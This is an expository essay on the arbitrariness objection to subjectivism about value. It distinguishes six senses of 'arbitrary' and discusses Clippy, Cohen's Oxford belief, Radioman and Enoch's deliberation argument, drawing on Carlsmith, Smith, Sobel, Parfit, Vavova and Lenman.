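# The arbitrariness objection to subjectivism about value

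## Subjectivism, realism and the complaint

Subjectivism about value is the view that things are valuable for an agent because of the agent's attitudes, either what the agent wants or cares about now or what the agent would want or care about after learning more and thinking harder. Realists hold that some things are valuable independently of what anyone wants or would want. The arbitrariness objection, a common complaint against subjectivism, is roughly that an agent just happens to have certain attitudes and could have had others, so those attitudes are too accidental to make anything valuable. The dispute belongs to metaethics, which asks what value is and where it comes from, rather than which things have it.

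A simple case is Clippy, an imagined machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a version in which the programmers typed this goal into one fixed place, Clippy's "utility function slot" (a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how well they meet a goal). Clippy's behaviour is evidence of the goal, but anyone with access to the slot could read the goal directly. Engineers could also make Clippy cleverer and better informed without changing the slot, and it would still be a paperclip maximizer.

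If subjectivism is true, paperclips are valuable relative to Clippy, and the explanation ends with the goal in Clippy's slot. It doesn't involve any feature of paperclips themselves, such as their usefulness for holding papers together. Carlsmith, who is broadly sympathetic to subjectivism, wrote that the goal governs what is valuable relative to Clippy just "in virtue of being the stuff that the agent is made out of". He added that this is part of the arbitrariness and contingency that bothers realists. Clippy's goal is contingent, meaning that it could have been different. If the programmers had typed "staples", staples would now be valuable relative to Clippy, and the explanation would again end with the goal in the slot.

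Carlsmith did not develop the remark, but Michael Smith had already made it into an argument about human agents, in a passage that Sobel (2019) quotes in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*. Smith observed that a person might have started with any set of desires, including one that the same careful process of justification would have turned into a desire for the opposite thing. He concluded that what the person's desires recommend is arbitrary, and that arbitrariness tends to undermine whatever authority a consideration seemed to have. "Arbitrary" can mean several things here, and the argument is better on some meanings than on others.

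### The terms of the dispute

An evaluative attitude is a desire, care, commitment, endorsement or judgement by which an agent favours or disfavours something. An agent's make-up is the set of attitudes and dispositions the agent actually has, whatever caused them.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whereas a motivating reason explains why somebody acted. The same consideration can be both. Asarnow, in *Rational Internalism* (2016), borrows Donald Davidson's example of stepping on someone's toes, which may both explain and justify an indignant response. Spite, however, can explain an insult without justifying it. The dispute over subjectivism is about normative reasons. When Carlsmith calls something valuable "relative to" an agent, he means that it gives that agent normative reasons, and does so for its own sake and not merely as a means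 to something else. A subjectivist who grants that paperclips are valuable relative to Clippy is therefore making a claim about Clippy's reasons, and need not think that she has any reason to make paperclips herself.

Subjectivists disagree about which attitudes count, but they agree that value ultimately depends only on attitudes. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, defined subjectivism about reasons as the thesis that only an agent's contingent concerns ultimately ground that agent's reasons. The word "only" distinguishes subjectivism from a hybrid position that, according to Kirwin in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, is widely held among realists, on which some value has its source in the agent's own attitudes and some does not. Sobel's later paper opens with a woman who loves Lagavulin whisky and therefore has some reason to choose it over whiskies she likes less. It would be strange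 to tell her that she must first show that it is better. Some philosophers deny that attitudes ground reasons even in this case, and Sobel counts Smith and T. M. Scanlon among them.

Realism is the view that some things are valuable independently of anyone's actual or idealized attitudes. Sobel takes his account of this independence from Russ Shafer-Landau, on which nobody's approval, real or hypothetical, makes the relevant claims true. A realist can still locate all value in the mind, for example by holding that pleasure is the only good, provided that pleasure would be good whether or not anyone endorsed it.

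To idealize an agent is to imagine them improved in some specified way, such as being fully informed or coherent. Idealizing subjectivism grounds value in the attitudes the agent would then have. In Carlsmith's formulation, something is valuable relative to an agent if and only if, *and because*, the agent would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after undergoing some idealization procedure. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) points out that most of the influential subjectivist theories of well-being have been of this type, and traces them back to John Stuart Mill's test of what people prefer when they know both options well.

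### What "because" adds

A realist could accept the whole formula if it did not include the words "and because". Suppose that friendship is valuable independently of anyone's attitudes, and that a fully informed agent would know this. The agent would then come to favour friendship. If the same were true of everything else of value, the agent's attitudes would match the truth about value exactly, and the "if and only if" would hold. But the agent would favour friendship because it is valuable, so the agent's attitude would not explain why it is valuable.

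Sobel marks the difference by saying that, for subjectivists, desires "ground" what is good for someone rather than merely "track" it. His earlier paper *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (Sobel 2001) drew the same distinction between an account of what makes it true that a person has a reason and an account of how to find out whether she has one. An old version of the question appears in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Even if the gods loved all and only pious acts, his question would still be open.

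Agreement among idealized agents would not settle whether realism or subjectivism is true either. If they all ended up favouring the same things, a realist could say that they had all found the same independent value, while a subjectivist could say that their shared attitudes made those things valuable. Carlsmith's definition allows for the subjectivist's reading, so long as the attitudes explain the value.

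An attitude can also affect what someone should do without grounding anything. A realist who thinks pleasure is good in itself will say the jazz lover should go to the jazz club, because liking jazz causes her to have pleasure there. Another realist might think that beauty has independent value and that loving beautiful things is valuable too. For this realist, the love counts because its object merits it. Sobel tests for a real disagreement by asking whether an attitude can give reasons when nothing about its object called for that attitude. Subjectivists must say it can, since on their view an object calls for an attitude only by way of other attitudes the agent has or would have.

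### What an agent is "made of"

Carlsmith's phrase about the stuff an agent is made out of conflates three relations that the argument needs to distinguish. The first is causal, as when a line typed by programmers gave Clippy its goal, or growing up on the coast led a woman to love the sea. The second is physical. Clippy's goal consists in some pattern of charge in its memory, and the woman's love of the sea consists in some state of her brain. The third is grounding, in which the goal makes paperclips valuable relative to Clippy, or the love makes a life by the sea valuable for the woman.

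The arbitrariness objection concerns whether an attitude can ground the value of its object. A realist can accept everything a biologist or an engineer might say about an attitude's causes and physical basis. A person's belief that seven is prime also has a cause, probably a teacher, and a physical basis in the brain, and neither casts doubt on whether seven is prime. The realist rejects the further claim that having an attitude makes its object valuable. Nobody makes the corresponding claim about the number, that believing seven is prime makes it prime.

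The subjectivist also does not rely on any particular causal history. If an electrical fault had put the paperclip goal into the slot, it would count for just as much as one the programmers chose with care. Causes are still indirectly relevant to the objection, since they show how easily an agent might have had other attitudes. How much that possibility matters is a separate question that is harder than it looks.

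### Why people become subjectivists

Many people come to subjectivism because they doubt realism. Values that hold independently of all attitudes look unlike anything else we know of, and it is unclear how anyone could detect them. One realist reply is Derek Parfit's view that truths about reasons have "no ontological implications", meaning that they can be true without any special properties existing, either in space and time or in some other part of reality. Carlsmith quotes this in another essay, *The despair of normative realism bot*, and finds it obscure. He suspects that the position is unstable, and that its defenders must in the end settle for the natural world or add something to it. Subjectivists avoid the problem because everyone already believes in agents and their attitudes.

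A second attraction of subjectivism is the idea, associated with David Hume, that facts alone do not set ends and that an agent must already have them. Clippy can learn from metallurgy how to get more paperclips out of a ton of steel, but on this view no discovery about steel could show Clippy that it ought to pursue something else.

Others start from the connection between value and motivation. Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, gave the best-known argument of this kind, using a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, since all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of reflection on what he does care about would lead him to enlist. Williams argued that if something is a reason for acting, somebody could act for it, and it would help to explain what he did. But only what motivates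 a person can explain what he does intentionally, and the family mean their claim to be true even though nothing in Owen inclines him towards the army. So its truth alone could never explain his enlisting. Owen might come to believe the claim and enlist because he believed it. But to reach that belief by reasoning, he would have to acquire a new motivation, and he has no existing motivation to reason from. Williams thought it very plausible that all claims like the family's are false.

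Subjectivism fits this picture. If desires both move people to act and ground their reasons, that explains why reasons can move people. This connection with motivation makes subjectivism appealing, but it does not rule out realism. Sobel, who defends subjectivism, asked in 2001 what it means to say that a person "could" act for a reason. If it means only that he does so in some possible situation, then hardly any reason would fail the test, because a situation in which he acts for it only after radical brain surgery would count. If it means that he could get there by sound deliberation from his present motivations, then Williams has assumed what he set out to prove. Asarnow accepts that reasons must be able to motivate, but interprets the requirement so that it is compatible with objective values.

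### Petrol and gin

Williams supplied the standard example of a problem for the simplest kind of subjectivism, on which every actual desire gives a reason. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. If he drinks it, his desire and belief explain why, and he acts rationally relative to his false belief, but he only *thinks* he has a reason.

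Williams diagnosed the mistake in two ways, depending on how one describes the desire. If the man wants to drink gin, nothing is wrong with his desire, but he is wrong about what would satisfy it. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, the desire itself rests on a false belief. The desire gives him no reason to drink from the bottle in either case. The first purpose of idealization is to correct such mistakes by considering what the man would want if he knew what the bottle contained. He would no longer want to drink from it, so the subjectivist can say that he was mistaken without appealing to any value beyond the man's own concerns.

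However, correcting an agent's factual mistakes can leave its goals unchanged. Once the man learns about the petrol, he still wants gin. Clippy might pull a lever that starts a shredder, believing that it starts a paperclip press. Better information would lead it to pull another lever, but its goal would stay the same. Removing factual mistakes helps agents achieve their goals, but the realist's complaint was about the goals themselves.

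Idealizing subjectivists usually have more than this in mind. Carlsmith's list of possible idealizations includes vivid acquaintance with the facts, consistency, and the removal of attitudes that the agent does not endorse. Humans have no slot to read and their attitudes often conflict, so they may need such idealization before there is a settled answer about what they value. It is disputed, though, whether a subjectivist is entitled to prefer improved attitudes to actual ones. Smith's argument applies to the improved attitudes too, since improvement has to begin with whatever desires the agent already has.

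Is it a sound objection to subjectivism that an agent merely happens to have the attitudes they do? If so, does idealizing those attitudes answer the objection, or do the idealized attitudes still depend on the ones the agent happened to start with?

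## What "arbitrary" can mean

Someone who calls an attitude arbitrary may mean any of six things: that the agent could have had a different attitude, that nothing justifies it, that something irrelevant to its merits caused it, that it draws a line where there is no relevant difference, that someone picked it at random or at will, or that nobody would favour it over its rivals from a neutral standpoint. Smith argues that because a person might have begun with other desires, the desires they actually have lose their authority. That step may require the desires to be arbitrary in a further sense.

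### Contingent attitudes

A woman wants to take the long way to work because she heard on the radio that the bridge is closed. If she had left the radio off, she would have wanted to take the bridge. Her desire is contingent, but it isn't arbitrary in any of the other five ways. She can justify it, because the bridge is closed and she needs to get to work. The report that caused the desire is relevant to which route is better. The desire draws no odd distinctions, and she didn't form it by tossing a coin. Even a stranger who doesn't care whether she gets to work can tell that the long way will take her there and the bridge won't.

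One such example is enough to show that contingency doesn't entail any of the other five charges. The objector can fairly reply that this desire depends on another one, the desire to get to work, and that the complaint was about basic attitudes, which aren't based on any further attitude. This leaves open whether a contingent basic attitude must also be arbitrary in some other way.

### Unjustified attitudes

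An attitude is unjustified, in the sense that matters here, when nothing counts in favour of having it. Someone may be unable to say what counts in favour of an attitude even though something does. For example, a man may have had a good reason to distrust a colleague but have since forgotten it.

An attitude could be unjustified without being contingent. Suppose that the feeling of pain isn't bad before anyone dislikes it, so that nothing justifies the dislike, and that no creature could feel pain without disliking it. The pain itself would then cause the dislike, nobody would have chosen to dislike pain, and a neutral observer would have no rival attitude to compare with the dislike.

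A basic attitude isn't automatically unjustified either. A woman may love her friend without basing that love on anything else she cares about, and a realist can say that the friend's good qualities justify it. Subjectivists can't say this, because they think only other attitudes could justify her love. If they are right, an agent's most basic attitudes have no justification, except perhaps whatever support they give one another. This follows from subjectivism and from the attitudes being basic, and it would follow even if the agent could not have had any others. Whether an unjustified attitude can still give reasons is a separate question.

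### Irrelevant causes

People often dismiss a view by saying that someone holds it only because of where she grew up. A causal explanation of a belief is embarrassing only if the cause does nothing to support the belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives an example in which the cause also justifies the belief. He believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen.

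G. A. Cohen used himself as an example in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000). In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work in philosophy because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers then thought it very important to distinguish analytic truths, which are true just because of what the words mean ("All bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which depend on something more. W. V. Quine, the leading philosopher at Harvard, had argued that there is no such distinction. Cohen worked hard at the arguments in Quine's article and decided that they failed. But most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he couldn't believe that this was an accident. He concluded that, in some sense of "because", he accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, which is no reason to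 think it sound.

Cohen was troubled because, as far as he could tell, a Harvard student had arguments against the distinction that were as good as his own arguments for it. The contingency of his belief wasn't enough to trouble him. He pointed out that someone who learned as a child that the earth is round might have believed it flat after a different upbringing, but needn't worry about this, because his grounds for thinking it round are overwhelming. Cohen held that people lack good reason to believe one thing rather than a rival if they can't justifiably think their grounds better than the other side's. It seems to follow that his belief was irrational, along with many religious and political convictions that people get from their upbringing. Cohen found the argument hard to fault and the conclusion hard to accept, and he left the matter as a paradox.

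In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) tries to explain when such discoveries should trouble us. She defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as one that affected the belief but doesn't bear on its truth. She too distinguishes irrelevant influence from contingency, since an irrelevant factor might have made the belief inevitable. To adapt one of her examples, if a dictator brainwashed a population so thoroughly that nobody could have believed anything else, their beliefs would still be suspect.

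In Vavova's main example, a volunteer watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. She finds the data compelling. Afterwards the experimenters tell her that hidden images in the video primed half of the volunteers to interpret the data in a particular way, and that they can't disclose whether she was one of them. She can't reason that pets do help, that she believes they do, and that she must therefore have been in the unprimed half, because this relies on the judgement that is in doubt. Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it.

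Leaving aside his view of the distinction, Cohen regards Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy, yet their students come away with opposite beliefs about it. They can't all be right, so at least one of the schools has led its students into error, and Cohen has no independent reason to think it was Harvard. The principle therefore implies that he should be less confident in his view. Vavova assumes here that "there is a fact of the matter" about the distinction. Without that assumption, the difference between the two groups of students wouldn't show that anyone had made a mistake.

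White thought the worry was really about disagreement with other intelligent people. The brainwashed population is a problem for this view because nobody in it disagrees. On either account, the worry arises only if there is something for the believer to be wrong about. Children who grow up in different cities come to support different football clubs, and nobody infers that most of them are mistaken. Cohen found the influence of upbringing less unsettling for feelings than for beliefs.

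Judgements of quality are harder to classify. Cohen discussed Brian Barry's example of two people who see the same play and disagree about how good it is, although they may agree about its particular merits and faults. Barry saw nothing irrational in their keeping their views. Cohen thought it peculiar for them to do so if they attributed the disagreement simply to their backgrounds. Cohen is right if there is a single truth about how good the play is. But if its value is relative to each of them, both may be correct, and their backgrounds explain why different things are true for each.

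If subjectivism is true, there is no independent truth about which an agent's most basic attitudes could be mistaken, so learning where they came from can't show that they probably are. An objector who says that an attitude's cause was irrelevant to its merits assumes that the attitude has merits and that another sort of cause would have been relevant to them. Realists believe in such merits, but they can't take them for granted in an argument against subjectivism. Evolutionary arguments raise the same worry against realists, who believe in an independent truth that natural selection might have led people to miss.

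Part of the worry remains even so. An upbringing can give someone false beliefs and attitudes that depend on them, like the desire to drink from the bottle in Williams's example. It can also give someone attitudes that conflict with their other attitudes. A man who despises snobbery might discover that he looks down on people with a certain accent because his parents did. Vavova makes a parallel point about belief, that even if the same evidence permits more than one rational response, people can fall short of their own standards, and an irrelevant influence may be a sign that they have. Idealizing subjectivists can add that an agent may be wrong about what they would favour after idealization. A woman who learns that her present loyalties come from propaganda has some evidence that she would give them up if she knew more.

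In all these cases the agent can check the attitude against the facts or against something else she cares about. She can't do this with an attitude on which all her others depend. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess his belief in the distinction independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes, which would leave him nothing to assess it with. Vavova's principle therefore doesn't require him to revise it. Clippy is in a similar position with its goal. If it set the goal aside, it would still know a lot about paperclips and staples, but it would have no basis for preferring either.

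### Lines without a difference

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man who cares greatly about people less than a mile from his home and little about anyone further away. He gives generously after a fire or flood within the mile, but he won't help people a mile and a quarter away. This difference in concern isn't a policy to limit his giving, which a small charity might sensibly adopt because its volunteers need some rule to follow. Parfit thought the man's attitude irrational, because the fact that a stranger is just over a mile away is no reason to care less about him.

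Parfit thought it wasn't irrational to care equally about everyone, or to care more about one's own community, and he allowed that even a complete lack of concern for others, though deplorable, might not be irrational. But he objected to letting a merely positional property make such a difference. He gave a similar example about time, in which a man cares half as much about pain more than a year away as he does about pain within the year, and so would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks in eleven. Future Tuesday Indifference, in which someone doesn't care about pain that will fall on a Tuesday, has the same structure.

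This differs from having an unjustified attitude. The man can justify his concern for the flood victims nearby, since they are suffering, but the same justification applies to the victims a quarter of a mile beyond the line. The complaint also doesn't depend on his concern being contingent, because it is about what he cares about, not how he came to care. If human beings had evolved so that none could care much about anyone over a mile away, there would still be no relevant difference between the people on either side of the line. Someone who cares equally about everybody draws no such line, even though she might have turned out differently.

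A subjectivist may find it hard to call the man's concern arbitrary at all. If he cares about distance for its own sake, and would still do so after any amount of reflection, then distance seems relevant for him. Parfit rejected the view, which he attributed to Hume's followers, that a pattern of concern is open to rational criticism only if it involves a mistake in theoretical reasoning.

### Picking

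In an old philosophical puzzle, a donkey known as Buridan's ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves, because it has no more reason to go to one than to the other. A shopper faced with two identical tins of soup just takes one. She has a good reason to take a tin but no reason to take that one in particular, and it would be foolish to go hungry while looking for such a reason. Her picking is arbitrary, but there is nothing wrong with it. If another customer takes her tin, she can take the other and lose nothing.

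Parents' love for their child is as contingent as the shopper's choice. If they had met a year later, they would have had a different child and loved that one. But they didn't choose their child from the possible ones, and they can't decide to love another child instead. They would be horrified if someone offered to exchange their child for one just as healthy and charming. The shopper might as well have had the other tin, but the fact that the parents could have loved another child doesn't mean they might as well do so now.

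An attitude also isn't picked just because something that caused it was picked. Vavova describes Cohen's choice of Oxford as "essentially a whim". This is slightly harsh, since he had a reason, though not a philosophical one. But even if he had tossed a coin, his belief in the distinction wouldn't have been a whim, because he had worked through the arguments. Similarly, Clippy would not have picked its own goal even if its programmers had tossed a coin between paperclips and staples.

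### Stepping back

In *The Absurd* (1971), Thomas Nagel described how people can step back from their lives and look at their own concerns from outside. From there, even the concerns they take most seriously appear arbitrary. Velleman, in *Life Absurd?*, quotes Nagel's observation that this doesn't detach anyone from life. Nagel thought life was absurd because people go on caring even so. He gave the example of a mouse that becomes self-aware, which would return to its frantic life with doubts it couldn't answer and purposes it couldn't abandon.

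The charge is that someone neutral between an attitude and its rivals would find no reason to favour it. Baker (2016), in *Contingency in Korsgaard's Metaethics*, gives a fitting example in which one person identifies as a soldier and commits herself to fighting in a third world war, while another identifies as a pacifist and refuses. If the only reason for either decision is that it suits an identity the person endorses, an onlooker can't tell which of them is right.

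Whether an attitude looks arbitrary depends on how many of their own concerns the onlooker sets aside. A referee is neutral between two teams but still cares about the rules, and so can favour one team's claim to a penalty. Someone who had set aside every concern would have no basis for favouring one basic attitude over another, unless realists are right and there are values to be found from that standpoint. If subjectivism is true, every basic attitude is arbitrary in this sense, including any that no agent could lack. Perhaps a mouse can't help having mouse purposes, but they would still look arbitrary to Nagel's mouse when it considered them from outside.

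### Devotion to a home town

Anna grew up in Swansea and is devoted to it. She follows its news, gives money to its hospital and hopes to grow old there. If her parents had moved to Leeds before she was born, she would have felt the same about Leeds. Her devotion is therefore contingent, but it is harder to settle whether it is arbitrary in some of the other senses.

She could try to justify her devotion to Swansea by mentioning its beach, but another town may have a better one, and she isn't tempted to transfer her devotion there. A better answer is that Swansea is her home and she has spent much of her life among its people. Some will accept this shared history as a justification for her loyalty, while others will think it only explains her loyalty.

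Whether Anna's upbringing was an irrelevant cause of her devotion depends on what the devotion involves. Vavova points out that a factor can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Someone's birth in San Francisco has no bearing on whether her beliefs about gay rights are true, but it does bear on whether she is right about where she was born. Similarly, Anna's childhood in Swansea is no evidence that Swansea is the finest town in Britain. If she believes that it is, she should suspect that she would have said the same of Leeds if she had grown up there. But her childhood is highly relevant to whether Swansea is her home, which may be all she claims.

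| Charge | Does Anna's devotion meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She could have had a different attitude | Yes | A childhood in Leeds would have made her devoted to Leeds |
| Nothing justifies it | Disputed | It depends on whether a shared history can justify loyalty |
| Something irrelevant to its merits caused it | Only in part | Her childhood doesn't support a belief that Swansea is the best town, but it does make Swansea her home |
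| It draws a line where there is no relevant difference | No, as described | She would meet the charge if her concern dropped sharply at the municipal boundary |
| Someone picked it at random or at will | No | She didn't select Swansea, and can't switch to Leeds by deciding to |
| No neutral observer would favour it over its rivals | Yes, for Swansea over Leeds | Someone with ties to neither town has no basis for preferring her devotion to that of a person from Leeds |

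A neutral observer might still approve of each person's devotion to their own town, but can't favour Anna's town over the others. This would be true even if people couldn't help loving the place where they grew up, so the contingency of her devotion isn't what makes it arbitrary in this sense.

An objector who begins with contingency needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about value, and which premise depends on what "arbitrary" means. If Smith meant only that a person could have had other desires, he still has to explain why that undermines the authority of the desires they have, when it doesn't undermine the woman's reason for taking the long way to work. If he meant that nothing justifies the desires a person starts with, he needs the premise that an unjustified desire can't give anyone a reason. If he meant that the desires have irrelevant causes, he needs the premise that there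 is an independent truth about value to which those causes are irrelevant, which subjectivists deny.

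## Can an attitude held for no reason give reasons?

If subjectivism is true, nothing justifies an agent's most basic attitudes, except perhaps the support they give one another. Some realists think that this leaves agents with no reasons at all. Their argument has three premises:

1. If subjectivism is true, all of an agent's reasons come from the agent's basic attitudes.
2. If subjectivism is true, agents have no reason to hold their basic attitudes.
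3. An attitude that an agent has no reason to hold can't give that agent reasons.

It follows that if subjectivism is true, nobody has a reason to do anything. But people surely have a reason to leave a burning building, so subjectivism must be false.

This argument depends on its third premise, a backing requirement on which an attitude gives reasons only if there are reasons to hold it. Contingency plays no part in the argument.

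Jonathan Dancy and Derek Parfit have argued roughly this way, and Shemmer's *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination* (2013) sets out their arguments step by step. Dancy held that desires can transmit the reasons people have for them but can't add to those reasons. In *On What Matters*, Parfit allowed that one desire can give someone a reason to have another, and that such chains can be long. But each chain starts from a desire that no other desire supports. He thought nobody could defensibly claim that such a desire gives reasons, and he concluded that subjective theories are built on sand.

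### Where the chain begins

*Rationality and Reasons* (Parfit 2001) describes someone who wants medical treatment only to restore his health, health only to finish a great work of art, and to finish it only to be famous after his death. If he wants posthumous fame for its own sake, the chain of desires ends there. A subjectivist can trace his reason to get treatment back to his desire for fame, but if nothing else he cares about supports that desire, there is no further reason to find.

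Subjectivists can hardly deny that all reasons come from basic attitudes, since that is more or less what they believe. Realists who hold the hybrid view deny it, because they think only some reasons come from attitudes. But the backing requirement is a problem for them too. If it is true, a groundless fondness for Lagavulin gives nobody a reason to order it, even if value has other sources.

Even a subjectivist can say that people sometimes have reasons for basic attitudes, such as wanting something for its own sake. Parfit described a power-hungry businessman who lies in the sun because his doctor has warned him that his health will suffer unless he learns to relax. He wants enjoyment only because poor health would hinder his pursuit of power. Suppose he can't relax until he comes to love sunbathing for its own sake. His ambition then gives him a reason to acquire that love. But this only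 postpones the objection, because the realist will ask what reason he has for his ambition.

Shemmer gives a bolder answer. He accepts the backing requirement, but argues that a desire that gives someone a reason to act also gives them a reason to keep the desire. Suppose that a man's desire to play chess gives him a reason to play, that he has no reason to keep the desire, and that no other reasons bear on the matter. Then it would not be irrational for him to will the desire away, if he could. But doing so would also remove his reason to play, and Shemmer thinks it is irrational to will away a reason one is aware of when all else is equal. So the man must have had a reason to keep his desire.

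Parfit thought it clearly false that desires can support themselves in this way. If they could, a fully informed desire to be in pain next year would give someone a reason to keep that desire. Shemmer replies that a desire gives reasons only if the agent endorses it. On the account he adopts, agents endorse a desire when they have a policy of treating it as a reason and that policy doesn't conflict with their other policies of this kind. Most people have a policy against giving weight to passing desires that will make them suffer later, so for them a desire for future pain gives no reasons of any sort. Shemmer suggests that this is why Parfit found the case so clear, and that Parfit's intuition is a poor guide to the reasons of an unusual agent who endorsed the desire.

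That may be right about the intuition, but the self-supporting desire is a strange solution. If a desire can back itself, any desire that would otherwise have given reasons can meet the backing requirement, so the requirement no longer rules out much. A realist who doubted that the desire for fame could support anything is unlikely to be persuaded by the claim that it also supports itself.

It is also doubtful that subjectivists need the remedy. A lifeguard has a reason to watch the pool during her shift. She may have no particular reason to remain a lifeguard, and she can resign at the end of the week, giving up her reason to watch the pool, without being irrational. Shemmer might say that her reason comes from the swimmers' safety, which doesn't depend on her job. But their safety gives her a reason to sit in the high chair all afternoon because she has the job, and it gives the man selling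 ice cream no such reason. If she can give up her reason by giving up the job, perhaps the chess player can give up his by giving up the desire. In that case he needs no reason to keep the desire, and subjectivists can concede that basic attitudes aren't supported by reasons, provided they deny that attitudes need such support.

### The man and the radios

An example from Warren Quinn's essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place* seems to support the backing requirement. Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees to be off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. The state explains why he turns on a particular radio, but Quinn can't see how it gives him even a weak reason to do so. In his words, it "does not make the act sensible".

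Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree with him and add detail to the case. Radioman, as they call him, acts intentionally. He will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes someone has wired them to explosives. He has no further purpose in turning them on and feels no attraction to doing so.

Quinn gave no argument for his verdict, and Smithies and Weiss try to supply one. They hold that someone has a reason only if, on reflection, it would be rational for them to believe they have it. They mean reasons that bear on what it is rational to do given limited information, not on what a fully informed adviser would recommend. When Radioman reflects, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening to the radio, doesn't enjoy pressing the switch and isn't helping anyone. He can learn that he is disposed to turn on radios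 by watching himself do it, but this gives him no more reason to continue than noticing a tic would. He should conclude that he has no reason to turn them on.

Subjectivists can accept all of this. Radioman has no reason to be in his strange state, but he also has no liking for what it makes him do, and either fact could explain why he has no reason to turn on radios. To find out which one matters, suppose he still has no reason to be in the state, but the thought of every radio in the building being on delights him, and he feels a pang whenever he passes a silent one. He can't justify this enthusiasm either, but it is now much less obvious that he has no reason to press the switch, if doing so is no trouble. Smithies and Weiss would say he has one, because they think feeling positively about a prospect gives a person at least some reason to bring it about. They also conclude that the original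 Radioman has no desire to turn on radios, since on their account a desire gives reasons only by disposing someone to have such feelings.

Quinn's example counts against the view that any state that moves people to act gives them reasons. Few subjectivists need that view. Shemmer's subjectivist requires endorsement, and Sobel appeals to attitudes such as liking and loving.

A realist might reply that feelings matter because they present their objects as good. Someone who is attracted to the thought of a swim seems to see something good in it, and if nothing is good independently of her attitudes, this appearance is an illusion. Smithies and Weiss leave open whether feelings are like this. They are more sympathetic to the view that to feel attracted to the swim is to have a positive attitude towards it, without representing it as having a further property of goodness. On that view, the feeling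 can't be an illusion about value, but whether it needs a justification remains open.

### Deliberating about what to do

David Enoch bases an argument for realism on what it is like to deliberate. In *Taking Morality Seriously*, he discusses someone who is deciding between a career in law and one in philosophy. She assumes that some answers are better than others, and tries to "eliminate arbitrariness by discovering (normative) reasons", whereas the shopper with the identical tins of soup just picks. Telling her that her desires will settle the matter doesn't help, because while she is deliberating she knows that they are merely her desires. She can notice that she wants the status of a barrister and then ask whether that desire should count for anything.

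Enoch concludes from this that deliberators are committed to irreducibly normative truths, meaning truths about reasons that are not just truths about anybody's psychology or about the natural world. He thinks that nobody can rationally give up deliberating, and that everyone therefore has grounds to believe in such truths. An earlier paper, *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, models the reasoning on a familiar argument in the philosophy of mathematics for believing in numbers because science can't do without them. Enoch claims that people need normative truths in order to deliberate, not that such truths are needed to explain anything.

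If he is right, this supports the backing requirement. A deliberator who finds that there is no reason for one of her desires would have to treat that desire as an arbitrary fact about herself, and acting on it would be a kind of picking.

Lenman (2014) replies in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation* that people can deliberate perfectly well by the standards their own concerns provide. Someone choosing a career wants to earn a living, to find the work neither dull nor overwhelming, and to do something useful. If she chooses badly, she may end up miserable or out of work. Some choices are therefore better than others, and she is not choosing arbitrarily, as she might when taking a tin off a shelf.

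Lenman contrasts Radioman with Albert, who turns on a radio to hear Bach's Mass in B minor. Albert loves the piece and knows he will enjoy it. He has checked that nobody needs him for the next hour or so, and he thinks listening to great music belongs in the kind of life he wants. Unlike Radioman, who has one isolated impulse, Albert has thousands of desires and can scrutinize each in light of the others.

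The realist will say that Albert's concerns are still arbitrary as a whole, because each may get some support from the rest but nothing supports them all. Lenman grants that they are ultimately the concerns that people like Albert happen to have. He coins the word "schmeliberation" for trying to do well by such concerns without caring about the independent truths Enoch believes in. A schmeliberator can succeed or fail, because her aims set a standard, and she doesn't feel as if she is choosing arbitrarily. Schmeliberating feels just like deliberating. If so, the experience of deliberating can't show that people are trying to find independent truths. Lenman imagines that Enoch stops believing in irreducibly normative truths. Enoch would still care about his family and justice, and he would still have to decide what to do about them.

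Enoch anticipated this kind of problem. He noted that the more deliberation involves, the more plausible it is that it requires irreducibly normative truths, but the less plausible it is that nobody can opt out of it. Lenman objects that Enoch never finds a version of deliberation that makes both claims plausible. The imagined loss of faith makes this objection persuasive, because people can't stop deciding how to live but seem able to do it without believing in irreducibly normative truths.

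Enoch's remark about "merely" our desires also gives a misleading picture of deliberation as subjectivists understand it. When Albert decides to listen to Bach, he is thinking about the music and whether anyone needs him, not about his desires. Lenman points out that people's practical thinking is about whatever their desires are about, and much of this isn't about themselves. A deliberator can therefore reject "I want it" as a reason and still have reasons that depend on what she cares about. She may also doubt a particular desire and test it against the rest. Enoch's argument works only if she can't stop at *any* set of concerns, however deep and coherent, and ordinary deliberation doesn't go that far. For example, a father deciding how to look after his sick daughter doesn't first look for a reason to care about her.

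### Conditions and reasons

A theory can make reasons depend on attitudes without treating the attitudes themselves as the reasons. Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) opens with Ronnie, who loves dancing, and Bradley, who hates it. The fact that there will be dancing at a party tonight is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. On Schroeder's view, this fact is Ronnie's reason, and his love of dancing is a condition that explains why it is a reason for him. Schroeder denies that someone must have a reason for an attitude before it can explain this. According to Shemmer, Schroeder calls the opposing view the "trickle-down theory" and rejects it mainly because he thinks its consequences are unacceptable.

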